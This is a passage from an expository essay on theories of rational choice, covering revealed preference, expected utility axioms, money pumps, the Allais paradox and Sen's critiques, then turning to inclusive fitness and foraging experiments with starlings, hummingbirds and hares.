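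Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a full statement and proof of Afriat's theorem. For any finite list of purchases at positive prices, the following are equivalent:

1. The purchases fit some preferences under which the buyer is never completely satisfied, so that there is always a basket close to any given one that she would like better.
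2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. The purchases fit a utility function that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing. Concave means, roughly, that extra amounts add less and less.

The proof also gives a way to build such a function. Suppose that on her second visit our shopper had bought 1 loaf and 7 cheeses instead, again for 9. She could still have afforded her first basket, but the new one would have cost 15 on the first visit, when she spent 10, so her choices are consistent. Let a be the number of loaves and b the number of cheeses, and let the utility of a basket be the smaller of a + 2b − 10 and 2a + b − 7. Her first basket, (2, 4), has a utility of 0. Every basket she could have bought for 10 or less on that visit has a utility of 0 or less, because a + 2b is what it would have cost. Her second basket, (1, 7), has a utility of 2, and no basket that cost 9 or less on the second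 visit has a higher one. She therefore behaves as if she were maximising this function, though many other functions would also fit her two purchases.

The requirement that she is never completely satisfied is essential. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, we could explain any purchases by giving every basket the same utility, because a person who is indifferent to everything might buy anything. Even with the requirement, a shopper cannot violate GARP, whatever she buys, if her income rises so quickly that on each visit she spends more than enough to buy any earlier basket but too little to buy any later one.

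Economists can also measure how inconsistent a shopper's choices are. In 1973 Afriat proposed shrinking all her budgets by the same proportion until the conflict between her choices disappears. For the shopper with 4 loaves and 1 cheese, this happens when her budgets fall just below 8/9 of what she spent, because on her second visit she spent 9 and the basket she passed over cost 8. Her efficiency score is about 0.89, while a perfectly consistent buyer scores 1. Researchers have recently given the same kind of test to language models.

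A high score does not show that the shopper has calculated anything, or that she has the goal the function describes. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson noted that a falling apple can be described either as accelerating at a constant rate or as following a path that minimises a certain quantity added up over the fall. For him, a maximum principle was a concise way to describe behaviour, and physicists can use one without supposing that the apple has a goal.

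### Choices among lotteries

A shopper knows what she is buying, but most of an agent's choices have uncertain results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with these in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They considered preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. Textbooks now usually give four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
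- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: if P is better than Q, then a chance p of P, with R otherwise, is better than the same chance p of Q, with R otherwise. This holds for every R and every p above zero, and the same goes for indifference.

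Each axiom has its critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes completeness as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality. Continuity rules out caring infinitely more about one thing than another. If someone prefers two pounds to one, and one pound to death, continuity implies that she would accept some small enough chance of death for the second pound. Many people say they would never take such a risk, but they cross busy roads to save a pound. The case for independence is that P and R will never both happen. Butter makes bread better because we eat them together, but a prize you would have won if the coin had landed the other way doesn't make the prize you did win any better.

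The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers lotteries with higher expected utility. In symbols, if the outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, this is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

To find such a function for a particular person, we only need to ask her about lotteries. Say that A is a front-row seat at a concert, B is a seat in the balcony, and C is missing the concert. She prefers A to B and B to C. We give A the value 1 and C the value 0. Then we offer her a choice between B for sure and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and we change p until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, B must have the same expected utility as the lottery, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

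If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 20, the front row gets 120, the balcony 90 and missing the concert 20, and she will still rank every lottery as before. The theorem allows only changes of this sort, in which we multiply by a positive number and add a constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ in their zero points and the size of their degrees. So it is meaningless to call the balcony seat 70 per cent as good as the front row, because the ratio on the second scale is 75 per cent. Ratios of differences stay the same on both scales, so we can say that moving from C to B is worth 70 per cent as much to her as moving from C to A. But this comparison is based on the gambles she would accept, so it may reflect her dislike of risk as much as her enjoyment of music.

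With a few more answers, we can start to predict her choices. Suppose we find in the same way that a standing ticket, D, has a utility of 0.4. A coin toss between A and D then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, the same as the balcony seat, so she should be indifferent between the two. If she clearly prefers the seat, either she has violated one of the axioms or her preferences have changed since we asked.

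An agent who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is already maximising expected utility, whether or not she has heard of it. They were therefore not telling people to pursue utility as a further good beyond concerts and money, though they are sometimes read that way.

### Savage's subjective probabilities

People seldom know the probabilities outside a casino. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician L. J. Savage showed how to derive them from preferences too. He considered preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each way the world might turn out. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, leads to a wet walk if it rains and a comfortable one if it doesn't. Savage derived a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome from seven postulates about such preferences. An agent who satisfies the postulates prefers the act with the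 highest expected utility, calculated with her own probabilities.

We can find one of those probabilities by offering someone a choice between two bets. One pays £100 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays £100 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. We change the number of red balls until she does not care which bet she has. If she is indifferent when there are 30, her probability for rain is 0.3. This method assumes that £100 is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. If her roof leaks, she will need the money more when it rains, so she may choose the bet on rain even though she thinks rain unlikely. Savage had to assume that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state of the world in which it occurs.

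One of Savage's postulates expresses what he called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. Savage thought that he should therefore buy without waiting for the result. The principle plays the same role for acts in Savage's theory as the independence axiom plays for lotteries.

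Like Bayes' rule, Savage's postulates allow an agent to start with almost any probabilities. But Savage recognized that they are also too demanding, because an agent who satisfied them would know everything that follows logically from what she already knows. If someone offered her a bet on a remote digit of π, she would have to work out the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that allowing for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

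### Are cycles a mistake?

Both theorems need transitivity, and people sometimes violate it. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. They had a reason for each choice, because the partner they preferred was better on two of the three qualities.

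Donald Davidson compared preference with length. He argued that we could not make sense of measuring length with numbers if "longer than" were not transitive, and that "preferred to" is similar. Veit reports that the economist Paul Anand answered by comparing preference with results in a sports league. The best team can lose to a lower-ranked team that happens to have the right players to beat it, and nobody thinks the results are contradictory. May's students compared partners much as a league compares teams. Davidson's comparison shows why assigning utilities requires transitivity, but it gives the students no reason to want utilities assigned to their preferences.

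The money pump is meant to give them one. Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an early version in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value* (1955). Mr S. can become a full professor at $5,000 a year, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full professor to associate, and associate to assistant, because each time the extra prestige outweighs $500. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because $1,000 is too much to give up. Suppose he starts with the offer of the assistant professorship, and the head of department charges $25 for each change:

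1. Mr S. prefers associate to assistant, so he pays $25 and becomes an associate professor.
2. He prefers full professor to associate, so he pays another $25 for the promotion.
3. He prefers assistant to full professor, so he pays $25 more for that.

He is back where he started and has lost $75. The head can now begin again.

For this to work, Mr S. must want each change enough to pay for it, even after the earlier payments. His preferences must stay the same throughout, and he must regard the assistant professorship at the end as the same thing he had at the beginning. The head must know Mr S.'s preferences and be able to supply all three jobs. Mr S. must also decide on each offer without thinking about the next.

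If he knows that the head will make these three offers and no others, he can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. As a full professor, he would pay to become an assistant. So if he pays to become a full professor, he will end up as an assistant, and he would rather stay an associate. He therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and has paid $25 for a job he prefers to the one he had. But Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that a trader who returns with a new offer after every refusal can exploit even an agent who reasons backwards.

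Mr S. could also stop answering the head's letters. Defenders of the argument reply that he should not need to, and that something is wrong with preferences that would have him pay to end up where he began, even if nobody ever takes advantage of them. That seems right if he cares about the money and about nothing in the trades themselves. Even so, this money pump works only against cyclical preferences. Deriving completeness or independence from the threat of a sure loss requires further arguments.

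### The Allais choices

The best-known early evidence against expected utility concerned independence. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that he had put to many people, including Savage. In dollars, and with a lottery of 100 tickets, they look like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
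| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they do not want to risk a certain million. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because a 10 per cent chance of winning is nearly as good as an 11 per cent chance and the prize is five times bigger. No utility function allows both. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 requires

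u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0),

and if we take 0.89 u($1m) from each side, this becomes

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 requires the opposite. In the table, gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do gambles 3 and 4. If we cover up that column, the choice between gambles 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between gambles 3 and 4.

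Savage had also preferred gambles 1 and 4. In his book he said that he still felt drawn to these choices, but that after arranging the prizes by ticket he switched to gamble 3 and believed he had corrected an error. Allais saw no error, because a reasonable person may care about the spread of possible results as well as their average utility. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students written arguments for both positions in 1974, few of those who had violated the principle changed their minds.

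The pattern does not depend on huge prizes. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to imagine choosing between a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The certain sum was chosen by 82 per cent. When Kahneman and Tversky removed a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 or a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, 83 per cent chose the gamble on 2,500. Economists and psychologists responded with theories that abandon independence, including prospect theory, regret theory and rank-dependent utility.

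We can also keep independence by treating getting nothing in gamble 2 and getting nothing in gamble 4 as different outcomes. A person who draws ticket 1 in gamble 2 gets nothing and knows that she gave up a guaranteed million. A person who gets nothing in gamble 4 would probably have got nothing anyway. If the first outcome has a lower utility, the contradiction disappears. This distinction may well describe what many people feel, but it resembles the reply that Monday's apple and Tuesday's apple are different goods, which an economist can use to excuse any choice.

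### What would count as an inconsistent choice?

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker wrote that nearly everyone agreed rational behaviour was "consistent maximisation of a well-ordered function". DesRoches and Wells, in *Pluralism about rationality in economics*, point out that Becker was mainly interested in markets and thought that a market could respond rationally to a change in prices even if the people in it did not.

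Amartya Sen attacked the wider use of this idea in *Rational Fools* (1977). If we define a person's preference as whatever she chooses, and her interests as whatever she prefers, then she can avoid pursuing her own interests only by being inconsistent. Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment as ways of caring about others. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel ill, and you act to stop it, you are acting from sympathy, and you gain something when the torture stops. If it does not make you worse off, but you think it wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. Someone acting from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for her. A single ranking cannot represent this difference, and Sen called someone who used one ranking for her interests, values and choices a rational fool. He later described rationality as subjecting one's choices,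 including one's objectives and values, to "reasoned scrutiny", which is close to the classical standard.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argued that we cannot judge choices inconsistent by looking only at the choices, because choices, unlike statements, cannot contradict each other on their own. His example was a guest at a dinner party who takes nothing when only one apple is left in the bowl, because she does not want to deprive anyone else. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. She is only being polite, but her choices break a standard rule of consistent choice, under which adding a second apple should not lead her to take the apple she would otherwise refuse.

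People can also learn something from a menu. In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. If he had offered you tea or cocaine, you might have gone home. The tea would be the same, but you would have learned something about your host from the extra option.

An economist can deal with both cases by describing the options in more detail. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and tea with an ordinary acquaintance is different from tea with one who keeps cocaine. These descriptions are sensible because we understand what politeness and caution are. Sen had also remarked, in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), that we would hardly call someone rational if she consistently did the exact opposite of what would achieve her aims.

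The agent may change as well as the options. In his 2006 chapter, Kacelnik discussed a diner whose apparent cycle disappears once we notice that his hunger has changed. Suppose he arrives hungry and takes stew over salad. Half an hour later he takes salad over sorbet, and at the end of the evening he takes sorbet over stew. If we write down only the dishes, his preferences go round in a circle. Now let the utilities depend on how full he is:

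| | Stew | Salad | Sorbet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Half full | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Full | 0 | 2 | 5 |

At every stage he has a complete and transitive ranking, and he chooses the dish with the higher number. Nobody can exploit these preferences to keep taking money from him either, unless they can make him hungry again at no cost. The axioms apply to preferences at one moment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that experiments on transitivity have often confused these with preferences at different moments.

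Murray Rothbard argued in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) that this undermined Samuelson's method altogether. Two purchases on different days can conflict only if the buyer's tastes have stayed the same, and he saw no reason to assume that they had. The woman who bought 4 cheeses one week and 4 loaves the next may have had different guests. Rothbard kept only the claim that each choice demonstrates a preference at the moment of choosing. Critics had already called this kind of claim a tautology. He defended it as a truth about human action that needs no test, but because no behaviour could contradict it, it doesn't help us predict what anyone will do next.

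Economists have sometimes changed their account of who is choosing. Demand studies used to treat a household as a single buyer, but the data often violated the conditions this implies. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand, economists then turned to models in which household members have different preferences and bargain with one another. This was an improvement, since couples do disagree about money and the new models have testable consequences of their own. But the success of these models does not change the earlier finding that the data often violated the single-buyer model.

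If we divide the options finely enough, we can treat every complete history of the world as a separate outcome and assign the highest utility to the one that happened. Every agent is then consistent, including one that acts at random. To make consistency testable, a researcher has to decide beforehand which differences between the options matter and which features of the agent may change its preferences.

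This would not be difficult for the diner. We could give him the same lunch every day, offer him one pair of dishes each evening at seven, and vary the order of the pairs. We would state beforehand that only the dish and his hunger count, and measure his hunger by how long ago he ate and how much. If he still repeatedly chose stew over salad, salad over sorbet and sorbet over stew, no utility function of dish and hunger could explain his choices. He might say that the sorbet tastes better on Thursdays, but we would need to observe his choices on more Thursdays to test that.

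## Rationality as fitness: biology since 1964

We had to decide what the diner might care about before we could test him for consistency. A biologist studying a bird has less to decide, because natural selection favours some effects of the bird's behaviour over others, whatever the bird prefers.

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out which effects these are in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour* (1964). He wanted to explain why some animals harm themselves to help others. A worker honeybee that stings a bear dies, usually without leaving any offspring. If selection favoured only the animals with the most offspring, it should have eliminated such behaviour long ago.

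Hamilton's explanation was that relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes. Suppose a gene makes a bird help its sister. The bird raises fewer chicks of its own, which costs the gene some copies, but the sister may carry the gene too, and then her extra chicks can make up the loss. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours helping when

rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the other animal gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, for half-siblings 1/4 and for first cousins 1/8. If a bird gives up one chick so that its full sister can raise three more, rb is 1.5, and selection favours the gene. If it does the same for a half-sister, rb is 0.75, and selection works against it.

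Hamilton calculated an animal's inclusive fitness by taking the number of offspring it raises, subtracting those it owes to help from others, and adding the extra offspring that its own help gives to relatives, weighted by r. Suppose a bird raises three chicks, one of which would have died without a neighbour's help, and enables its full sister to raise two chicks that she would not have raised otherwise. The bird's inclusive fitness is 3 − 1 + (1/2 × 2) = 3. Everything counted in this total is an effect of the bird's own behaviour, so we can imagine the bird trying to maximise it.

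### The organism as an agent

Biologists often ask what an animal "should" do, as if it were making a decision. From the late 1990s, Alan Grafen tried to give this habit a mathematical foundation. He proved several links between equations for how genes spread through a population and equations for an agent choosing the best of its available options. For example, if some organisms get more than others of the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise, their genes become more common. If no gene is spreading and no possible new gene could spread, every organism is choosing its best option. In 2006 he extended these results to inclusive fitness, assuming that the effects of helping simply add up.

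These links do not guarantee that a population will reach the best option. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are better protected than people with none, but people with two copies have a serious disease. When both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children inherit two copies and a quarter inherit none. Selection keeps the gene in the population but cannot give everyone the best combination.

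Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, asked in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) when it is reasonable to treat an organism as an agent with a goal. His main condition was unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's evolved traits all contribute to the same overall goal. A hare's ears, legs and caution all help it to survive and breed. But some house mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype, which a male with one copy passes to most of his offspring instead of half, even though mice that inherit two copies are often sterile or die before birth. The haplotype spreads at the expense of the mouse's other genes, so the mouse's genes don't all serve a single goal. Okasha was even warier of treating natural selection as an agent, as people do when they talk about what Mother Nature wants.

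### Counting chicks and eliciting utilities

The philosopher Sterelny points out in *From fitness to utility* that the mathematics of fitness and utility is much the same. But the quantities differ, and so do the mechanisms that fit actions to ends. To find the utility of a balcony seat, we had to ask the concert-goer which lotteries she would accept. We can measure a bird's fitness by counting its chicks, even if we have never seen it choose anything. A biologist can therefore say that a single choice was a mistake, whereas an economist needs at least two choices to compare.

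Offspring also have a natural zero, so six chicks are twice as many as three whatever scale we use. We could not say that the balcony seat was 70 per cent as good as the front row, because that ratio changed with the scale. We can also compare the number of offspring two birds have, whereas the theorems about utility give us no way to compare the utilities of two concert-goers.

Describing an animal's choices differently doesn't improve its fitness. We can write down a utility function for a reed warbler that likes feeding loud chicks, but the warbler still loses its own chicks when it raises a cuckoo. To explain the behavior, a biologist has to say how feeding the loudest chick helped earlier warblers to leave descendants. Sterelny warns economists against explaining behavior just by adding a preference for it. For example, putting a strong preference for sons into parents' utility function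 doesn't tell us why many parents in East Asia have preferred sons, even where women are scarce, because that preference is what we wanted to explain.

An animal cannot count its descendants before it acts, however. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, ask why we want food and sex when, biologically, these matter only for the offspring they help to produce. Part of their answer is that no individual has enough offspring to learn reliably which choices produce more. Suppose option A leads to two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B leads to two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal tries each once, adopts the one that did better, and picks at random if they did equally well. A does better with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9, so the animal adopts A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 =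 2/3 and the worse option, B, with probability 1/3. An animal that inherits a taste for A chooses correctly every time, because its taste reflects the results of many ancestors' choices.

An animal can inherit its tastes, but not knowledge of where food is on a given day. Robson and Robalino compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to a manager who knows more about its daily business. In their model, the best arrangement is for the individual to inherit a utility function over proxy goals, such as food, and work out for itself how to achieve them.

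### Starlings that walk or fly

Biologists call the quantity that an animal maximises in the short term its currency. In *To walk or to fly?*, Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001) tested three possible currencies on starlings that could get food either by walking or by flying. Flying brought in food faster than walking but used more energy. The researchers set the amount of flying needed for one reward at 11 different values, and for each they adjusted the amount of walking until the birds showed no preference.

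The point of indifference depends on which currency the birds are maximising. It might be the gross rate of gain (energy taken in per second), the net rate (energy taken in minus energy used, per second), or efficiency (energy taken in divided by energy used).

We can see the difference with some invented numbers. Suppose a reward contains S = 10 units of energy and requires f = 10 seconds of flying. Flying uses m_f = 0.6 units per second and walking uses m_w = 0.1. We want to find w, the number of seconds of walking per reward at which the bird is indifferent.

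If the bird cares only about gross rate, w is 10, because the reward is the same and only the time matters. If it cares about efficiency, w is 60, because a minute of walking uses 6 units, the same as ten seconds of flying. If it cares about net rate, flying gives it 10/10 − 0.6 = 0.4 units per second, so we need 10/w − 0.1 = 0.4, and w is 20. In general, for net rate,

w = 1 / (1/f + (m_w − m_f)/S),

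which with these numbers is 1 / (0.1 − 0.05) = 20.

An economist would call a bird rational whether it maximises gross rate, net rate or efficiency, but these goals can lead to different choices. If the walk takes 15 seconds, a bird maximising gross rate will fly, while a bird maximising net rate will walk. If it takes 40 seconds, the bird maximising net rate will also fly, and only a bird maximising efficiency will still walk.

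Net rate matched the starlings' indifference points better than either alternative, in both size and general pattern. We learn more from this than from fitting a utility function to choices already made, as Afriat's method does for a shopper, because each currency predicted particular indifference points and the predictions from two of them were wrong.

None of the currencies could explain why the birds spent much of their time doing nothing. *To walk or to fly?* suggests that a wild starling may face more danger from predators when it forages than when it rests, but about the same danger whether it walks or flies for its food. Net rate could then explain whether a starling walks or flies, even though it doesn't explain when the bird forages. The researchers also considered another explanation, that the effort needed for each reward was unnaturally predictable.

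Even when the birds maximised their net rate of energy gain, they were maximising a proxy for fitness. Bateson (2002) explains in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* that a faster rate leaves a wild bird more time for other things, such as breeding. A starling that isn't allowed to breed can't have more offspring by foraging better, but it still chooses between walking and flying in the same way.

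In another experiment, published in 1996, Bateson and Kacelnik gave starlings a choice between a fixed wait for food and a variable one, and shortened the fixed wait until the birds were indifferent. The birds behaved as if they worked out a separate rate for each meal and averaged the rates, which suggests that the proxy is not quite the long-run rate of gain either. Suppose the variable wait is 2 seconds half the time and 18 seconds the other half. The average wait is 10 seconds, but the average rate is (1/2 + 1/18)/2, or about 0.28 meals per second, the same as for a fixed wait of 3.6 seconds. A starling that follows this rule will prefer the variable wait to a fixed wait of 5 seconds, even though it will get its food half as quickly on average.

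### Hummingbirds and a third flower

The rufous hummingbird weighs about 3.5 grams, breeds high in the Rocky Mountains and feeds every 10 to 15 minutes from dawn to dusk. Bateson notes that a few bad choices can leave it without enough energy to survive a cold night, so we might expect selection to have made it a very good forager.

In *Context-dependent, risk-sensitive foraging preferences in wild rufous hummingbirds*, Hurly and Oseen (1999) offered the birds three types of artificial flower. One always held 30 microlitres of sugar solution. A low-variance type held 20 or 40 with equal probability, and a high-variance type varied more widely around the same average. When offered two types at a time, the birds preferred the constant flower to either of the others. When offered all three together, they preferred the low-variance flower to the constant one.

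*Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002) reports that every bird that took both kinds of test chose the low-variance flower more often when there were three types. This breaks regularity, the rule that adding an option should never increase another option's share of choices. Sen's polite guest broke a similar rule when a second apple appeared in the bowl, but her manners could explain her behaviour. We should also be cautious about the hummingbird result, because only four birds took both kinds of test.

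A bird that cared only about its average intake would be indifferent between the three flowers, so we first need to explain why it cares about variance. The best-known explanation is the risk of starvation. Researchers gave yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, a choice between three seeds every time and an even chance of six or none. At 19°C, when three seeds were enough to live on, the juncos preferred the certain three. At 1°C, when three were too few, they preferred the gamble, which gave them a chance of getting enough.

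This cannot be the whole explanation for the hummingbirds. Cognition in the Wild's *Risk Sensitivity* (2015), a page by a group that studies them, reports that poor rewards make them avoid risk more, the opposite of what the juncos did. Bateson describes a model of Hurly's that allows for this by adding a second threshold, the amount of energy a bird needs to breed. Suppose a bird needs 18 units to survive and 38 to breed. A constant flower gives 30, a low-variance flower gives 20 or 40, and a high-variance flower gives 10 or 50. The low-variance flower is the best choice because the bird always survives and can breed half the time. With the constant flower it survives but can never breed, and with the high-variance flower it can breed half the time but dies the other half.

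If the weather turns cold, the bird needs 25 to survive and 45 to breed. Only the constant flower is then safe, and a bird that can expect to live until another season should choose it. Hurly tested the model by changing the average amount of nectar, and the birds' preferences changed as it predicted.

The two thresholds explain why a bird might like the middle flower. But they give each flower a value that does not depend on which others are on offer, so they do not explain why the same birds preferred the constant flower when there were only two. The bird's own condition might explain the switch, as hunger might for the diner. Berg and Gigerenzer report Kacelnik's suggestion that animals trained on a set that includes a poor option end up with lower energy reserves and therefore choose differently. But Hurly and Oseen's third flower held as much nectar on average as the other two, so it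 should not have left the birds hungrier on average.

Kacelnik's suggestion fits the experiment by Bateson and colleagues better, because they added a flower that really was poor. They gave 16 wild hummingbirds a choice between a small flower with strong nectar (15 microlitres at 40 per cent sugar) and a large one with weaker nectar (45 microlitres at 30 per cent). In a second test they added a decoy with 10 microlitres at 35 per cent. The small flower beats the decoy on both volume and concentration, whereas the large one beats it only on volume. Shoppers tend to move towards an option that beats a decoy on both counts, so the researchers expected the small flower's share of choices to rise. It fell from 41 to 28 per cent, while the large flower's share fell from 59 to 54 per cent and the decoy took 17 per cent. If the decoy had drawn choices from both flowers in proportion to their original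 shares, it would have left them with about 34 and 49 per cent.

The researchers called these choices irrational but did not think the birds were behaving badly. With or without the decoy, the birds most often chose the flower with the highest net rate of energy gain.

John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston proposed another explanation in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014). They showed that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can still break the rules of consistent choice if its current options indicate what it will find next. Suppose a bird can have a small meal of 2 units that takes one minute or a large meal of 5 units that takes four. In a poor place, where it will find half a unit a minute over the next three minutes, choosing the small meal gives it 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 units in four minutes, so it should take the large one. In a rich place,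 where it will find 1.5 units a minute, choosing the small meal gives it 2 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5 units, so it should take the small one. If a worthless berry grows only in rich places, the bird should prefer the small meal when berries are present and the large one otherwise.

The bird can learn something about its surroundings from the berry, just as Sen's guest learned something about her host from the offer of cocaine. But an artificial flower predicts nothing unless the experimenter arranges it, so we would have to suppose that hummingbirds apply a rule that works in real meadows. We could test this by making an extra flower a reliable sign of good feeding for some birds and of bad feeding for others. Until someone shows that birds use such signals when they choose, a biologist who appeals to them can explain away almost any reversal.

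It is also unclear how common such reversals are. Bateson repeated Hurly and Oseen's test with eight starlings and found a weaker effect. Four preferred the low-variance option and three the constant one, and the birds tended to favour their first choice more strongly when offered three options. By contrast, Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik, in *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward*, found that starlings chose consistently when the options differed in how long the birds had to wait for food or how likely they were to get it.

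### Does success require consistency?

Berg and Gigerenzer concluded from cases like these that consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. They took examples of both points from Kacelnik and his colleagues. Some animals keep sampling poorer sources of food in case conditions have changed, so their choices can seem circular even though the sampling is useful. Female ruffs, which are wading birds, do worse when they follow the constant-ratio rule. Under this rule, a new option should draw choices from the others in proportion to how often each was chosen, which the decoy flower did not do.

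Kacelnik and his colleagues wanted to keep the axioms as a standard for assessing behaviour, but Berg and Gigerenzer preferred to study ecological rationality, which is how well an animal's or person's way of deciding fits the environment where they use it. In their view, researchers should find out what rule an animal follows and check how well it works where the animal lives, without first asking whether the animal's choices obey any axioms.

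No decision rule works in every environment. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, cite theorems showing that for every assumption a learner relies on, there is some environment in which the assumption misleads it. Take-the-best, for example, is the rule of deciding by the most reliable clue and ignoring the rest. Someone using it to choose between two restaurants might go to the fuller one without reading either menu. This works well in a town where people know the restaurants, but badly next to a coach park, where many of the diners are visitors who don't know them either.

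Berg and Gigerenzer are right that a consistency test does not measure success, but the hummingbird tests still gave evidence about how the birds choose. If a bird gave each flower a fixed value and divided its choices according to those values, the decoy would have drawn choices from the other two flowers in proportion to their values. It did not, so the birds probably compare the flowers with one another. To judge whether behavior is ecologically rational, we also have to decide what counts as success. If we judge the starlings by net energy alone, they should hardly ever rest, but their behavior may look sensible once we include the risk from hawks.

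### Good and bad years

So far we have assumed that selection favours whatever leads to the most offspring on average. This assumption can fail when all the animals in a population have good or bad luck at the same time.

Two hypothetical types of animal reproduce without mating and live for one year. The steady type always averages 1.5 offspring. The risky type leaves 4 or 0.25, with equal probability. Its mean is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125, so it seems better.

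If each risky animal has its own luck, the type's growth depends on the arithmetic mean. In a large population about half of the risky animals do well each year, so the type as a whole multiplies by about 2.125. If luck depends on the weather instead, all the risky animals have 4 offspring in a wet year and 0.25 in a dry one. After one wet year and one dry year their numbers have multiplied by 4 × 0.25 = 1, so they are back where they began. Growth now depends on the geometric mean, the square root of 4 × 0.25, which is 1. The table shows what happens to 1,000 animals of each type over ten years, five of them wet.

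| | Risky type | Steady type |
|---|---|---|
| Separate luck | about 1,880,000 | about 57,700 |
| Shared luck | 1,000 | about 57,700 |

Real populations do not grow like this for long, but if crowding kills the same proportion of each type, the ratio between them stays the same.

Shared luck can also favour animals that bet on the less likely outcome. Suppose six winters in ten are snowy. Every hare has three young, each of which turns white or brown and survives only if its coat matches the ground. A family that always turns white will die out in the first winter without snow. If each young hare in a family instead has a 60 per cent chance of turning white and a 40 per cent chance of turning brown, the family multiplies by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 in a snowy winter and by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 in a bare one, so it grows every year.

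A hare that turns brown has a 40 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 60 per cent if it turns white, yet selection still favours a family whose coat colour is left to chance. This conflicts with expected utility theory, because a lottery between white and brown can't have a higher expected utility than both white and brown. William Cooper discussed conflicts of this kind in *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989), and suggested that the classical theory might be wrong, or at least incomplete, and that evolutionary theory could supply a better one.

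Grafen dealt with such cases differently, arguing in a 1999 paper that animals that share risks can still be treated as maximising agents if we measure their success relative to everyone else's. If 60 of 100 young hares are white, each white one has a 60 per cent chance of being one of 60 survivors, so its expected share of the surviving population is 0.6/60, or 1 per cent. Each brown hare has a 40 per cent chance of being one of 40 survivors, so its expected share is 0.4/40, also 1 per cent. By this measure, turning brown is no worse than turning white, but a hare's best choice now depends on what other hares do. If 90 of them were white, a brown one would have an expected share of 0.4/10, or 4 per cent.

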